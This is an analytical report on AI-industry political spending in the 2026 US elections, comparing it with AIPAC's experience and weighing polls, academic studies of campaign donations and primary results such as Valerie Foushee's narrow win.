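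The spending made AIPAC famous just as its cause was losing support among Democrats. Ken Toltz, who began his career at AIPAC, told Michigan Public that before 2022 hardly one person in a thousand could have said what the group was. The war in Gaza then turned many Democrats against Israel. AIPAC had also angered them by endorsing 37 Republicans who voted to overturn the result of the 2020 presidential election.

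In the summer of 2025, three House Democrats said they would no longer accept AIPAC's support, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gaza conflict drives some AIPAC-backed Democrats to reject 2026 cash*. One was Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, whom AIPAC's super PAC had supported with about $2 million in 2022. In 2026, after her pledge, another lobby, Public First, supported her through its Democratic super PAC.

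By 2026, candidates were using their opponents' support from AIPAC against them. In Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, Abdul El-Sayed attacked Haley Stevens over it and won, although AIPAC's super PAC spent $30 million on the race. In New Jersey, the super PAC attacked Tom Malinowski, a pro-Israel Democrat who was open to conditions on military aid. He lost to Analilia Mejia, a much harsher critic of Israel.

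Past donations did not guarantee loyalty either. In July, 103 House Democrats voted for an unsuccessful measure to end American aid to Israel. They had collectively received roughly $11 million through AIPAC, according to the Washington Examiner's *AIPAC cuts funding to Democrats who voted to end Israel aid*. In response, AIPAC cut off donations through its PAC to 18 lawmakers it had endorsed, Jewish Insider's *AIPAC ends fundraising for endorsees who voted to cut off Israel aid* (2026) reports.

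AIPAC used its name less as the name became a liability. Before the Illinois primaries in March 2026, three new super PACs called Elect Chicago Women, Affordable Chicago Now and Chicago Progressive Partnership began buying advertisements. They formed late enough in the campaign to hide their donors' identities, according to The Intercept (2026). NBC News' *AIPAC super PAC funded big-spending Illinois groups* reports that filings after the vote showed AIPAC's super PAC had supplied $5.3 million of the $14.1 million that the first two raised, and its past donors had given millions more.

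Some of the advertising did not mention Israel. Chicago Progressive Partnership attacked left-wing candidates from the left, criticizing one for owning Tesla stock and another for her Republican views as a teenager, according to Axios' *AIPAC's plan to sink progressives* (2026). *AIPAC Splits in Illinois Races After $20M in Spending* (Shaw, 2026) reports that AIPAC's allies won two of the four races where they spent most heavily. Leading the Future's affiliate also supported one of the winners, Melissa Bean.

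On October 21, AIPAC announced that its PAC would stop endorsing candidates and donating to them. It will instead encourage its members to give directly, and its super PAC will continue. *AIPAC halts candidate donations and endorsements just weeks out from US midterms* (Cregor, 2026) reports that AIPAC had given nearly $25 million in 2026 through September. It also reports that the super PAC had spent about $53.5 million and that members, by AIPAC's count, had given candidates more than $90 million during the cycle. AIPAC therefore gave up what appears to be the smallest of the three channels.

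Casar and his allies can point to that announcement as a success, but it did not end AIPAC's influence. *AIPAC Isn’t Retreating. Here’s How It’s Already Shaping the Next Congress* (Lacy, 2026) reports that AIPAC or its super PAC spent on 333 of the 473 seats up for election in 2026, and that the candidates they supported usually won. A high win rate is weak evidence of influence, though, because a group can achieve one by supporting incumbents in safe seats.

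Lara Friedman, president of the Foundation for Middle East Peace, had expected AIPAC to work around candidates' refusals. In The Intercept's *AIPAC Is Retreating From Endorsements and Election Spending* (2025), she said that swearing off AIPAC's money "doesn't mean anything" on its own and that voters should ask where candidates stand on the issues. The same advice would apply to a candidate who refuses AI money and then votes as the industry wants.

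### What the cases suggest about AI money

A pledge to refuse direct gifts from the AI industry could probably spread quickly among Democrats, and most signers would keep it, because those gifts are small. But it would not affect the much larger sums that go to super PACs and dark money groups.

A pact like the People's Pledge could deter that spending, but it would be hard to arrange in a crowded primary. The 2012 agreement was designed for two candidates, so it was obvious who gained from an attack. When Leading the Future's affiliate attacked Alex Bores in New York, several rivals stood to gain, and under a pact they would have had to agree on how to divide the penalty.

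They would also have had to agree early, because candidates are more likely to sign before they know which of them the spending will help. In the spring the affiliate was still far outspending Public First's side, so a pact would have helped Bores. By the end Public First's side had spent more, and under the 2012 terms his campaign would have owed charity $7.5 million, half of what that side spent supporting him.

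If AI money becomes as toxic as AIPAC's, donors may get better at hiding it before they start giving less, and AI groups already use generic names. But Leading the Future would struggle to copy AIPAC's shift to individual gifts, because AIPAC has many members who can each give up to the legal limit, while Leading the Future depends on a handful of very rich donors. Anthropic's employees, many of whom already give to candidates, are better placed to replace a super PAC with personal donations.

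AIPAC's history is a poor guide to whether voters will turn against politicians who take AI money. Its support became a liability after a long war changed how Democrats saw Israel. Some of the hostility toward AIPAC also had little to do with campaign spending. The Democratic analyst Van Jones told Michigan Public that some critics falsely portray AIPAC as a front for a foreign government, which he compared to the old stereotype that Jews are disloyal. Anger at the AI industry has other causes, such as data centers and the fear of losing jobs. It could grow or fade with power bills and job losses, whatever candidates say about their donors.

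## What opinion polls show

In 2026 at least three polls came close to testing Ocasio-Cortez's prediction that Democrats who took AI money would lose trust. Politico published the first, and groups that want stricter AI rules released or presented the other two.

### Politico's hypothetical candidates

Public First, a firm unconnected to the AI network of the same name, conducted a poll for Politico in April, within weeks of Ocasio-Cortez's post. It asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates backed by different campaign groups. According to Politico's report, *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), respondents were "much less likely" to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI regulation than one whose backers wanted stricter rules for AI and tech companies. The report gives no percentages for these matchups.

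The gap may reflect a reward for candidates whose backers want strict rules, rather than a penalty for candidates with the other kind of backer. To isolate a penalty, the pollsters would have needed to include a candidate with no outside support.

Politico's report also describes the groups by their goals and does not mention respondents being told who paid for them. Someone who wants strict AI rules would naturally prefer a candidate whose allies want them too, whatever the source of the money. Respondents might have answered differently if they had known that the best-known donor to the groups favoring strict rules was an AI company, Anthropic. The poll is therefore better evidence that voters care what a donor wants than that they object to AI money itself. A pledge that treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike would make candidates disavow a kind of support that these respondents preferred.

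Few voters outside a poll would have known which group was helping a candidate. Only 9% of Americans said they had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association and 36% for Planned Parenthood's political arm. When pollsters asked which interest was spending the most on the midterms, the most common answer was oil and gas (29%), which was incorrect. The 9% may be too high, since people sometimes claim to recognize names they have never heard. It could also understate how many people the network had reached, because its advertisements ran under its affiliates' names.

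In April, then, the network's support was unlikely to hurt a candidate with most voters unless an opponent told them about it. Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, told Politico that until people know where money comes from, "a lot of people don't judge it". Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, thought his party should "make their spending an issue". A pledge could help because it gives a candidate who signs it a reason to talk about who is funding her opponent.

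### The comparison with AIPAC

On October 8, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a poll in which AI money hurt candidates more than AIPAC money did. This was probably the survey by the advocacy group Guardrails Action that Landymore (2026) describes in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*. The survey covered more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, which all had close Senate races. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate if they found out the candidate had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC.

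Charles Blaettler, political director of the super PAC Guardrails Alliance, said that AI super PACs were "more toxic with voters than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC". His super PAC, which works with Guardrails Action, was campaigning against candidates with AI backing, so it had an interest in that result. The poll's sponsor chose the questions and could choose which answers to publicize, though that doesn't make the numbers false.

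If Landymore's paraphrase is close to the actual wording, the question described something illegal, since a super PAC may not donate to a candidate. Most respondents presumably didn't notice. But a candidate who "accepted a donation" sounds more responsible for the money than one who was named in advertisements she could not stop, which is the more usual situation. Voters might be more forgiving of the second candidate.

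The phrase "less likely" also makes it easy to disapprove. A committed Republican can truthfully say AI money would make her less likely to vote for a Democrat, even though she was never going to vote for one. Respondents also learn about the donor without seeing any of the advertising the donor's money would buy, so the question can measure only the votes the money would lose. In a real campaign, many voters would see the advertisements and never learn who paid for them.

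Another result from the same survey suggests that respondents overstated how much they would change their behavior. A quarter said they would vote for the other party's candidate if that candidate took a hard line on AI companies and new data centers. Few Americans cross party lines for any reason, so it seems unlikely that this many would do it over AI.

The ranking may also be different among Democrats. AIPAC's support is a liability mainly with them, while Republicans are generally friendlier to Israel. A sample of all likely voters includes both groups, so AI money could rank as more toxic than AIPAC's overall but still be less toxic in a Democratic primary. Casar was talking to Democrats when he predicted that Leading the Future would become as toxic as AIPAC.

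In October 2025, ScheerPost's *Nearly half of Dems in competitive primary districts* (2025) reported on a survey of 850 Democratic voters, nearly half of whom said they could never support a candidate backed by AIPAC. "Never" is a much firmer commitment than "less likely", so this figure may indicate stronger feeling than the three quarters in the later Guardrails Action poll. A pollster could test this by asking Democrats the same question about both groups, with "never" as one of the answers.

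### What Democratic primary voters want from a nominee

The clearest support for Ocasio-Cortez's call comes from a survey by Hart Research, a Democratic polling firm. Between October 26 and November 3, it polled 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in South Carolina, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Michigan and Virginia, which it treated as early states in the 2028 presidential contest. It found that 83% of them wanted the party's next nominee to refuse campaign money from AI companies. Axios reported the results on November 16, and *美 민주 지지자들, 차기 대선 주자에 'AI 기업 거리두기' 요구* (박, 2026) gives the main figures in a Korean summary of the Axios story.

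Who Decides, a group that favors AI regulation, presented the results on November 7 at a meeting in San Francisco for Democratic officials, strategists, unions and advocacy groups. It presumably wanted to persuade them that AI would matter in the 2028 election. One of the organizers told Axios that people left convinced it would be an "AI election".

The poll had more than 3,000 respondents, so random sampling error is only about two percentage points. The main doubts concern the question. It asked what a nominee should do, and respondents can easily say that a politician should turn down a company's money. Nothing in the published results suggests that they had to weigh this against any drawback, such as the nominee having less to spend against a Republican. Gallego objected to refusing money for that reason, and a voter could share his objection and still be among the 83%.

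Most respondents also agreed with every other proposal on the published list. Of those polled, 91% wanted the nominee to have a plan for AI, 88% wanted the nominee to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year in office, and 76% wanted states to keep the power to regulate AI alongside the federal government. When every proposal is this popular, some people are probably agreeing with whatever the pollster reads out. But even if a third of those who wanted the nominee to refuse AI money didn't mean it, the rest would still make up 55% of the sample.

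A Democrat running for president can therefore be fairly confident that refusing AI companies' money would not offend primary voters. Whether it would win any votes is less certain. Every major Democratic candidate in the 2020 race refused corporate PAC money, so the promise didn't set any of them apart. By 2028, a pledge against AI money could be just as common and make as little difference. Signers might also give up very little money, since companies can't lawfully give to federal candidates from their own treasuries. The poll does not show whether the 83% would also expect a nominee to return a personal check from an AI executive or denounce a super PAC.

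### Whether people are catching on

Americans already disliked much about AI when Ocasio-Cortez wrote that people were "catching on". A national poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) in March 2026 found that 70% expected advances in AI to reduce the number of jobs. Two months later, a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) found that only 10% thought AI had a positive impact on society. News organizations and universities sponsored these polls, which makes the results less suspect than those of the advocates' surveys.

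It is harder to say whether opinion is changing, because small differences between questions can change the answers a lot. In Politico's April poll, 44% said AI was developing too quickly. In May, an Economist/YouGov poll put the figure at over 70%, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). By September it was apparently back down to half of voters, in a poll covered by *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). Opinion can't have swung that far in five months, so the pollsters probably offered different sets of answers, and they may also have drawn their samples differently.

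Advocates can take advantage of how poll questions are worded. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports 81% support for AI guardrails in places with close races. In Politico's poll, two thirds of Americans wanted lawmakers either to regulate AI strictly or to set broad principles for it. Some of the difference may come from the places surveyed, but it is also easier to agree to "guardrails" than to "strict regulations".

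Pollsters who track the same subject over time provide better evidence of a trend. Axios reports that the share of Americans with a negative view of AI in YouGov's polling rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. According to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), the Associated Press and the research center NORC found in September that Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the previous year. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic data firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January, but AI's importance to voters had risen more than that of any other issue.

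Ocasio-Cortez wrote the line directly after saying that the industry's money would be toxic, so she probably meant that people were noticing the money. The best available measure of that awareness is Politico's 9%, and no pollster seems to have repeated the question. Awareness may well have grown after the fight over Bores in New York, at least among people who saw the coverage, and a second poll could test this cheaply. If she meant instead that people were turning against AI, she was right, although much of the change came before her post.

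### Independents and Republicans

The Hart Research poll covered only likely Democratic primary voters, but the Guardrails Action poll implies that many other voters share their view. Democrats make up at most about half of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Even if all of them said AI money would make them less likely to support a candidate, at least half of the other voters must have said the same for the total to reach three quarters.

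In May 2026, NationofChange's *Too much money, too little democracy* reported a poll in which 61% of Americans said billionaires had too much influence on politics. Common Dreams reported that a poll of 2,257 likely voters, commissioned by the advocacy group Demand Progress, found very little trust in companies to "adequately prioritize safety".

| Poll | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
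| Politico, April 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 49% (Harris voters) | 46% (Trump voters) |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 77% | 68% |
| NationofChange's report, May 2026 | Billionaires have too much influence | 75% (Harris voters) | 55% (Trump voters) |
| Demand Progress, undated | Companies will adequately prioritize safety | 8% | 18% |

Independents were close to Democrats in the Demand Progress poll, at 9%. Republicans are nearly as worried as Democrats about the speed of AI, but noticeably less worried about the political power of the very rich. A pledge to refuse AI money draws on both concerns, so it would probably appeal less to Republicans than a promise to regulate AI would. Still, more than half of Trump voters think billionaires have too much influence. Republicans and independents also share Democrats' dislike of corporate PAC donations, according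 to CU Boulder's *Voters’ dislike of PAC donations cuts across political lines* (2025).

Republicans and Democrats may be growing further apart in their views of AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey of the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By May 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points, Axios (2026) reported. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. If this continues, a donation from an AI company will hurt a Democrat more than a Republican, which fits Ocasio-Cortez's emphasis on her own party.

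### How much AI mattered to voters in November

Voters can dislike AI money and still base their votes on other things. Two polls taken around the election seem to contradict each other on how much AI mattered. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*). But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that in his firm's survey AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

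Both figures can be right, because a voter who rates one issue at a time can call several of them major factors, while one who has to pick what mattered most must weigh AI against the cost of living. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's own exit polls were most concerned about the economy. The headline of Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) therefore goes too far if it rests on the 56%. Cygnal's figure is more useful to a candidate deciding whether to accept AI money, because it suggests that few voters would abandon her over AI alone. It also gives more reason to doubt that the quarter of respondents who told Guardrails Action they would switch parties would actually do so.

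Despite the low ranking, polls found discontent with the industry. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. CBS News also found large majorities against building data centers in voters' own communities, according to *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

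Democrats seem to have had an advantage on AI data centers, but its size is uncertain. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that battleground voters favored Democrats by 21 points on the issue in a Hart Research exit poll released by the advocacy group Climate Power. Knox reports that Democrats led on almost every issue in NBC's exit polls, so some of those 21 points may reflect a good year for the party.

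None of these questions mentioned campaign donations. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at a Newsweek event that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control. Such voters could easily come to resent a politician with AI donors, but most would first have to hear about the donors. Researchers can measure the effect of hearing about a donation by telling some voters about it and comparing their choices with those of voters who don't know.

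## What academic studies show about donations

Political scientists have run experiments on the effects of donations with members of Congress as well as voters. Unlike campaign filings, such research can test Ocasio-Cortez's claim that the AI industry is buying influence. None of the studies below covers AI companies' donations. The closest is about cryptocurrency, and most of the others are about older industries such as sugar and insurance.

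### Meetings for donors

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, emailed 191 House offices to ask for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All the representatives belonged to one party, and none had cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen of the group's members who had donated to political campaigns had agreed to attend. According to *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016), the group described the attendees as "local campaign donors" to a third of the offices and as "local constituents" to the rest.

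Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like to meet people who agree with them. Donors may therefore get more meetings than other people even if their money makes no difference. To address this, Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three in which the members of Congress had similar ideologies, environmental voting records and years in Congress. They then randomly chose one office from each group to hear about the donations.

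| Most senior person the group met | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Mentioning donations made little difference to whether an office granted a meeting, and the gap in the last row could easily be chance. But it made a large difference to who attended. The percentages for members and chiefs of staff equal eight of the 64 offices that were told about donors and three of the other 127. A gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the effect is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain because there were so few meetings.

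The experiment provides much less evidence about policy. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two conditions, and Congress never voted on it.

The study also does not show why the offices responded as they did. The emails did not say that the attendees had given to the member in question. Staff may have hoped for a future donation, feared that the attendees would donate to an opponent, or assumed that donors knew more about policy than other constituents. A pledge to refuse AI money would remove the first motive but not the others.

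Kalla and Broockman expect the effect to be at least as large for corporate executives, who have more to give. They seem right that politicians would be at least as interested in executives' money. But members of a grassroots group almost never met a senior official unless the office knew they were donors, whereas the president of OpenAI could presumably get a meeting without donating. Money may therefore buy more access for a little-known AI investor than for the head of a famous company.

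### Votes in Congress

Far more studies have examined whether donations affect votes than whether they help donors get meetings, but the evidence for an effect on votes is weaker. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, reviewed nearly 40 articles on PAC contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four instances, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

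Many of those articles could not establish whether donations influenced votes or votes attracted donations. If companies give to members who already support them, comparing members who did and did not get money will exaggerate its effect. If they give to undecided members, the recipients will look less supportive than the members who got nothing, which can hide a real effect. Some donors also give after a vote, as a reward.

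Ansolabehere and his colleagues illustrated the problem by analyzing the scores, from 0 to 100, that the US Chamber of Commerce gave House members for voting with business between 1978 and 1994. When they compared different members, allowing for party and the politics of the district, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score up to 2 points higher. An extra $50,000 from labor union PACs was associated with a score about 6 points lower. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30 points.

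Ansolabehere and colleagues then checked whether each member's score changed in years when she received more or less money. This method, which economists call a member fixed effect, removes the influence of anything constant about her, including a lifelong sympathy for business that would both attract donations and raise her score. With this correction, the effect of the money disappeared. They concluded that legislators vote almost entirely according to their own beliefs, their voters and their party.

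This is good evidence about direct contributions, but those were small. The average PAC gift to a candidate in 2000 was $1,700. PACs put only about $20 million into independent expenditures that year, out of nearly $3 billion in campaign money. The courts had not yet allowed super PACs. A politician may find it harder to ignore the $1.4 million that Leading the Future's affiliate spent on Jesse Jackson Jr. than a $1,700 gift.

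Ansolabehere and his colleagues took the title of their article from a puzzle that the economist Gordon Tullock posed in 1972. If donations buy policy, companies ought to give much more than they do. By one estimate, the sugar industry's contributions of about $192,000 in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. That return far exceeds what an ordinary investment pays, yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC. The researchers inferred that most donors give as people give to charity, because they care about politics and can afford it, rather than as an investment.

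That description fits the hundreds of gifts from Anthropic's employees better than the $50 million that Greg and Anna Brockman gave to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc. Ansolabehere and his colleagues found that 94 top executives of large corporations gave an average of $7,500 in political gifts, or about 0.05% of their annual pay.

The main evidence that donations do influence votes also comes from sugar policy. Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian's *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* compared two votes on amendments against the sugar subsidy. It also used fixed effects to account for how sympathetic a member or district already was, and found strong evidence that changes in contributions altered how members voted.

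The two results are compatible. The Chamber of Commerce score combines 12 to 20 bills, and a member's party and voters often have firm views on them. The sugar subsidy is one narrow program that costs each shopper very little, so a member can please the industry without voters at home noticing. If AI money follows the same pattern, it is unlikely to change a politician's position on a data center her constituents are protesting. It could more easily change a clause on who is liable when an AI agent causes harm.

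### Whether companies profit

Some researchers study whether donors end up better off, rather than tracking individual votes. In *Do campaign contributions buy favorable policies?*, Fouirnaies and Fowler (2021) studied the insurance industry, which is heavily involved in state politics. State governments regulate insurers closely, and some have changed their rules on corporate contributions. If contributions had been buying favors, insurers should have done worse in a state after it restricted contributions. Using objective measures of the industry's performance in each state over time, Fouirnaies and Fowler found little evidence that being able to give had helped insurers.

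This design avoids the problem of donors giving to their friends, because a change in the law affects friends and opponents alike. It also comes closest to testing a pledge that every politician signs and keeps. By that comparison, even universal refusal of direct gifts from AI companies might have little effect on policy. However, insurers could still lobby, and state limits on contributions to candidates do not necessarily cover independent advertising.

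Donations can also work in some places even when their average effect is small. Wen, in *Political Donations and Rent-Seeking*, found that health insurers who gave more to state officials received higher premiums from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans. The pattern appeared in states that already had more corruption, which she measured from news coverage. Officials there award contracts as well as write rules, and a contract can benefit one donor without helping the rest of the industry. AI companies also sell to governments, so a study that looked only at AI legislation could miss what some of them gain.

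Researchers can also use stock prices to measure whether donations benefit companies. If investors expect a company to profit from having backed the winner of an election, its stock should rise when the result comes in (Kellogg Insight, 2017). Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch reported in a Cato Institute brief that, on average, firms do not benefit when a candidate they funded wins.

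Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, found the opposite. He studied close special elections to Congress, in which luck largely decides whether a company has backed the winner. Companies that backed the winner gained 1.7% to 6.8% in stock market value relative to those that backed the loser. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $170 million to $680 million, compared with a PAC gift of a few thousand dollars. There are few close special elections, so a handful of unusual cases could distort the result. A company may also have other ties to a candidate it gives to, such as a factory in her district, and investors may be valuing those.

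### Influence by threat

All these studies measure money that donors gave, so they would miss any influence a donor gains by threatening to spend. Chamon and Kaplan (2013) formally modeled this idea in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*.

In the model, two candidates, A and B, compete for the vote of the median voter, the one in the middle who decides the election. She chooses A when

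b + ε + W(τ<sub>A</sub>) − W(τ<sub>B</sub>) + m<sub>A</sub> − m<sub>B</sub> > 0

Here b is the electorate's average lean toward A, and ε is a random swing. W(τ) is how the voter feels about the favors a candidate has promised to an interest group, and it falls as the favors grow. The last two terms are the money spent for each candidate. Only the difference between them matters, so a dollar given to B hurts A as much as a dollar taken from A.

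Suppose a group offers candidate A $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent, B, $10,000 if she refuses. Agreeing would put A $2,000 ahead and refusing would put her $10,000 behind, so agreeing is worth $12,000 to her, although the public record will show only a $2,000 gift. The group also has leverage over B, who would gain $10,000 if A refused. Chamon and Kaplan calculate that, across the two candidates, the unspent money has nine times as much influence as the gift.

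In this example, a pledge would reduce the pressure on A only from $12,000 to $10,000. If she refuses the group's money but still faces its threat, she stays level with B by giving in and falls $10,000 behind by holding out. If B signs too, the group can no longer threaten to give to him directly, but a super PAC can still run ads.

Chamon and Kaplan tested the model on donations rather than votes. Under the model, a group that relies on threats has no reason to fund both candidates in a race, and it should give mainly to likely winners, who will be in a position to deliver. House races from 1984 to 1990 fit this pattern. PACs that divided their money fairly evenly between the parties very rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, and they favored candidates who won easily.

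This test of the threat theory is indirect, because a PAC that wanted only access to lawmakers would also give to likely winners. Chamon and Kaplan point out, however, that standard models wrongly predict donations to both sides of a race. The AI networks' preference for safe seats in 2026 fits the threat theory, but also Leading the Future's stated wish to keep friends in both parties.

The theory fits super PACs better than the PACs Chamon and Kaplan tested it on. In their model, contribution limits weaken threats because a group cannot credibly threaten to give more than the law allows. Super PACs have no such limit. Leading the Future's side spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, more than a thousand times what an individual can give a candidate directly.

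The model assumes each candidate already knows what the interest group will do, so it does not explain why a group would make a public example of a candidate, as Leading the Future may have done with Bores. It also includes only one interest group. If a rival matched every dollar, the difference between m<sub>A</sub> and m<sub>B</sub> would return to zero and the threat would stop working, which is what Public First hopes for. Bores lost even with Public First's support, so such support may not reassure other politicians.

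The cryptocurrency industry has made threats of this sort almost openly. After Representative Al Green of Texas lost his seat in 2026, the super PAC Fairshake announced that "anti-crypto hostility carries real electoral consequences", Gizmodo reported. In May, Fairshake had $165 million and had not said which races it would enter, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). Its silence infuriated Republicans, who had just voted unanimously in committee for a bill the industry wanted. They were especially worried that Fairshake had not said whether it would oppose Sherrod Brown in Ohio, as it had in 2024.

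That shows politicians notice unspent money, but it doesn't show that the money changes their votes. To test whether it does, a researcher would need an event that changed the threat of spending but little else, such as a court ruling that suddenly allowed unlimited spending in some states but not others. Kalla and Broockman warn that researchers who count only the money spent may badly underestimate money's role.

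### Crypto money and House Democrats

In 2024 most House Democrats opposed legislation that the cryptocurrency industry wanted. In July 2025, 102 House Democrats voted for the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. The Clarity Act, a broader crypto bill, got 78 Democratic votes, more than twice the number expected. *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether crypto money helped explain who voted yes. Paul Jorgensen, who co-wrote the paper, has also predicted that AI money will influence Congress.

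The study covered 212 Democrats and, unlike the older studies, included independent expenditures. About two thirds of the money was advertising by crypto super PACs. The analysis controlled for each member's ideology and for the share of Hispanic residents and high-income households in the district. Every additional $1,000 from the industry was associated with a 0.2% rise in the odds of voting for the GENIUS Act. The rise for the Clarity Act was 0.1%, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

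Those percentages compound as donations grow. For a Democrat who would otherwise have had an even chance of supporting the GENIUS Act, the estimates imply that $10,000 would raise that chance from 50% to about 50.5%, $100,000 would raise it to 55%, and $1 million to 88%. The last figure is rough, because few members received close to that much. More than half of House Democrats had received less than $10,000, and a fifth had received nothing. If the estimates are right, direct support may have mattered for a few members but explains very little of why 102 voted yes.

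The study's conclusion may be wrong because it cannot rule out that the industry gave to Democrats who already liked crypto. Ideology scores only partly account for this, since a member can be liberal on most issues and still see promise in stablecoins. The donation totals also run to the end of July 2025, about two weeks after President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, so some donations may have been made to thank members for their votes.

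An earlier study by Ferguson and colleagues, on the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law, was better designed. It followed Democrats who had voted for the law and later had chances to weaken it. Each additional $100,000 in contributions was associated with a 13.9% increase in the odds of voting to weaken it. Because these members had all voted for the law, it is less likely that donors were simply giving to those who already agreed with them. But donors may still have spotted members whose support was weakening and given more to them.

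Threats would bias the crypto estimates in the other direction, making money look less important. A Democrat who had received nothing from Fairshake might have voted yes because she feared the same treatment as Brown, and the study would count her as a yes vote without Fairshake money. Such fear, if many members shared it, could explain the jump in Democratic support between 2024 and 2025. The loss of the White House could also explain it, since the Biden administration had been skeptical of crypto and had led most Democrats to oppose the earlier bill.

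The crypto study is the best available precedent for AI because Leading the Future copied Fairshake's methods. But voters care more about AI than about crypto. Few worry about stablecoin rules, while data centers have brought crowds to local meetings. A member of Congress who gives the AI industry what it wants is therefore more likely to face complaints from voters, so donations should have less influence on her vote.

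### How voters react to a candidate's donors

Experiments offer some evidence that the source of campaign money matters to voters, though less than Ocasio-Cortez's word "toxic" implies. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky, in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), showed people an attack ad from an outside group and told some of them who had funded it. Those who were told were more supportive of the attacked candidate. They seem to have discounted the ad once they knew whose interests were behind it.

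Earlier research had suggested that an attack ad from an unfamiliar group persuades people more than the same ad from a candidate, perhaps because viewers take the group to be less self-interested. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that disclosing the group's donors made the two kinds of ad about equally effective.

If AI money follows the same pattern, disclosure would make it less useful to a candidate but not harmful. An ad that works as well as the candidate's own advertising still helps, especially when someone else has paid for it.

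Another experiment by Dowling and Wichowsky suggests why an outside group's ad may do little harm to the candidate it helps. In *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015), they compared attack ads from candidates, parties and outside groups. Candidates suffered less backlash when a group attacked their opponent than when they did it themselves. Dowling and Wichowsky concluded that this was most likely because many voters do not connect a candidate with ads that somebody else sponsors. Few Americans in Politico's April poll had heard of Leading the Future, so most viewers of its affiliates' ads would have had little reason to make the connection.

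These experiments used donors from before the AI boom, and people may react more strongly to an industry they fear will take their jobs. Participants also answered questions soon after watching an ad, so the findings do not show whether the effect would last until an election.

The support a candidate gains by refusing money may differ from the support lost by taking it. Voters' dislike of corporate PAC donations suggests that a pledge to refuse money could help a candidate, but it doesn't show whether the votes gained would outweigh the lost advertising. Researchers studying AI money could at least compare the support an ad wins with the support lost when voters learn who paid for it. They could randomly divide voters into three groups. One would see no ad, another would see an ad for a candidate, and the third would see the same ad and learn that AI executives had paid for it. If Ocasio-Cortez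 is right, the candidate would do worst in the third group.

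## What the 2026 elections showed

If AI money is toxic, candidates who had its help in 2026 should have done worse than they would have without it. Nobody can rerun an election without the money, so the results are harder to interpret than those of an experiment. But the candidates and votes were real, and the sums were far larger than a researcher could spend. The primaries are a better test than the general election because the candidates in each primary belong to the same party, so a good or bad year for Democrats can't alone explain the result.

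### Foushee's narrow win in North Carolina

On March 3, about three weeks before Ocasio-Cortez's post, Representative Valerie Foushee beat Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner, in the Democratic primary for North Carolina's 4th District. Carolina Journal gives the unofficial result as 49.18% to 48.22%, a margin of about 1,200 votes. Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic super PAC, spent about $1.6 million supporting Foushee, much of it late in the campaign. Her campaign had reported raising just over $550,000 by February 11, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*.

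When she conceded, Allam wrote, "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress." WUNC's *Allam concedes to Foushee in Congressional primary, won't seek recount* (2026) reports that Foushee thanked her constituents for rejecting "baseless attacks from out-of-state groups".

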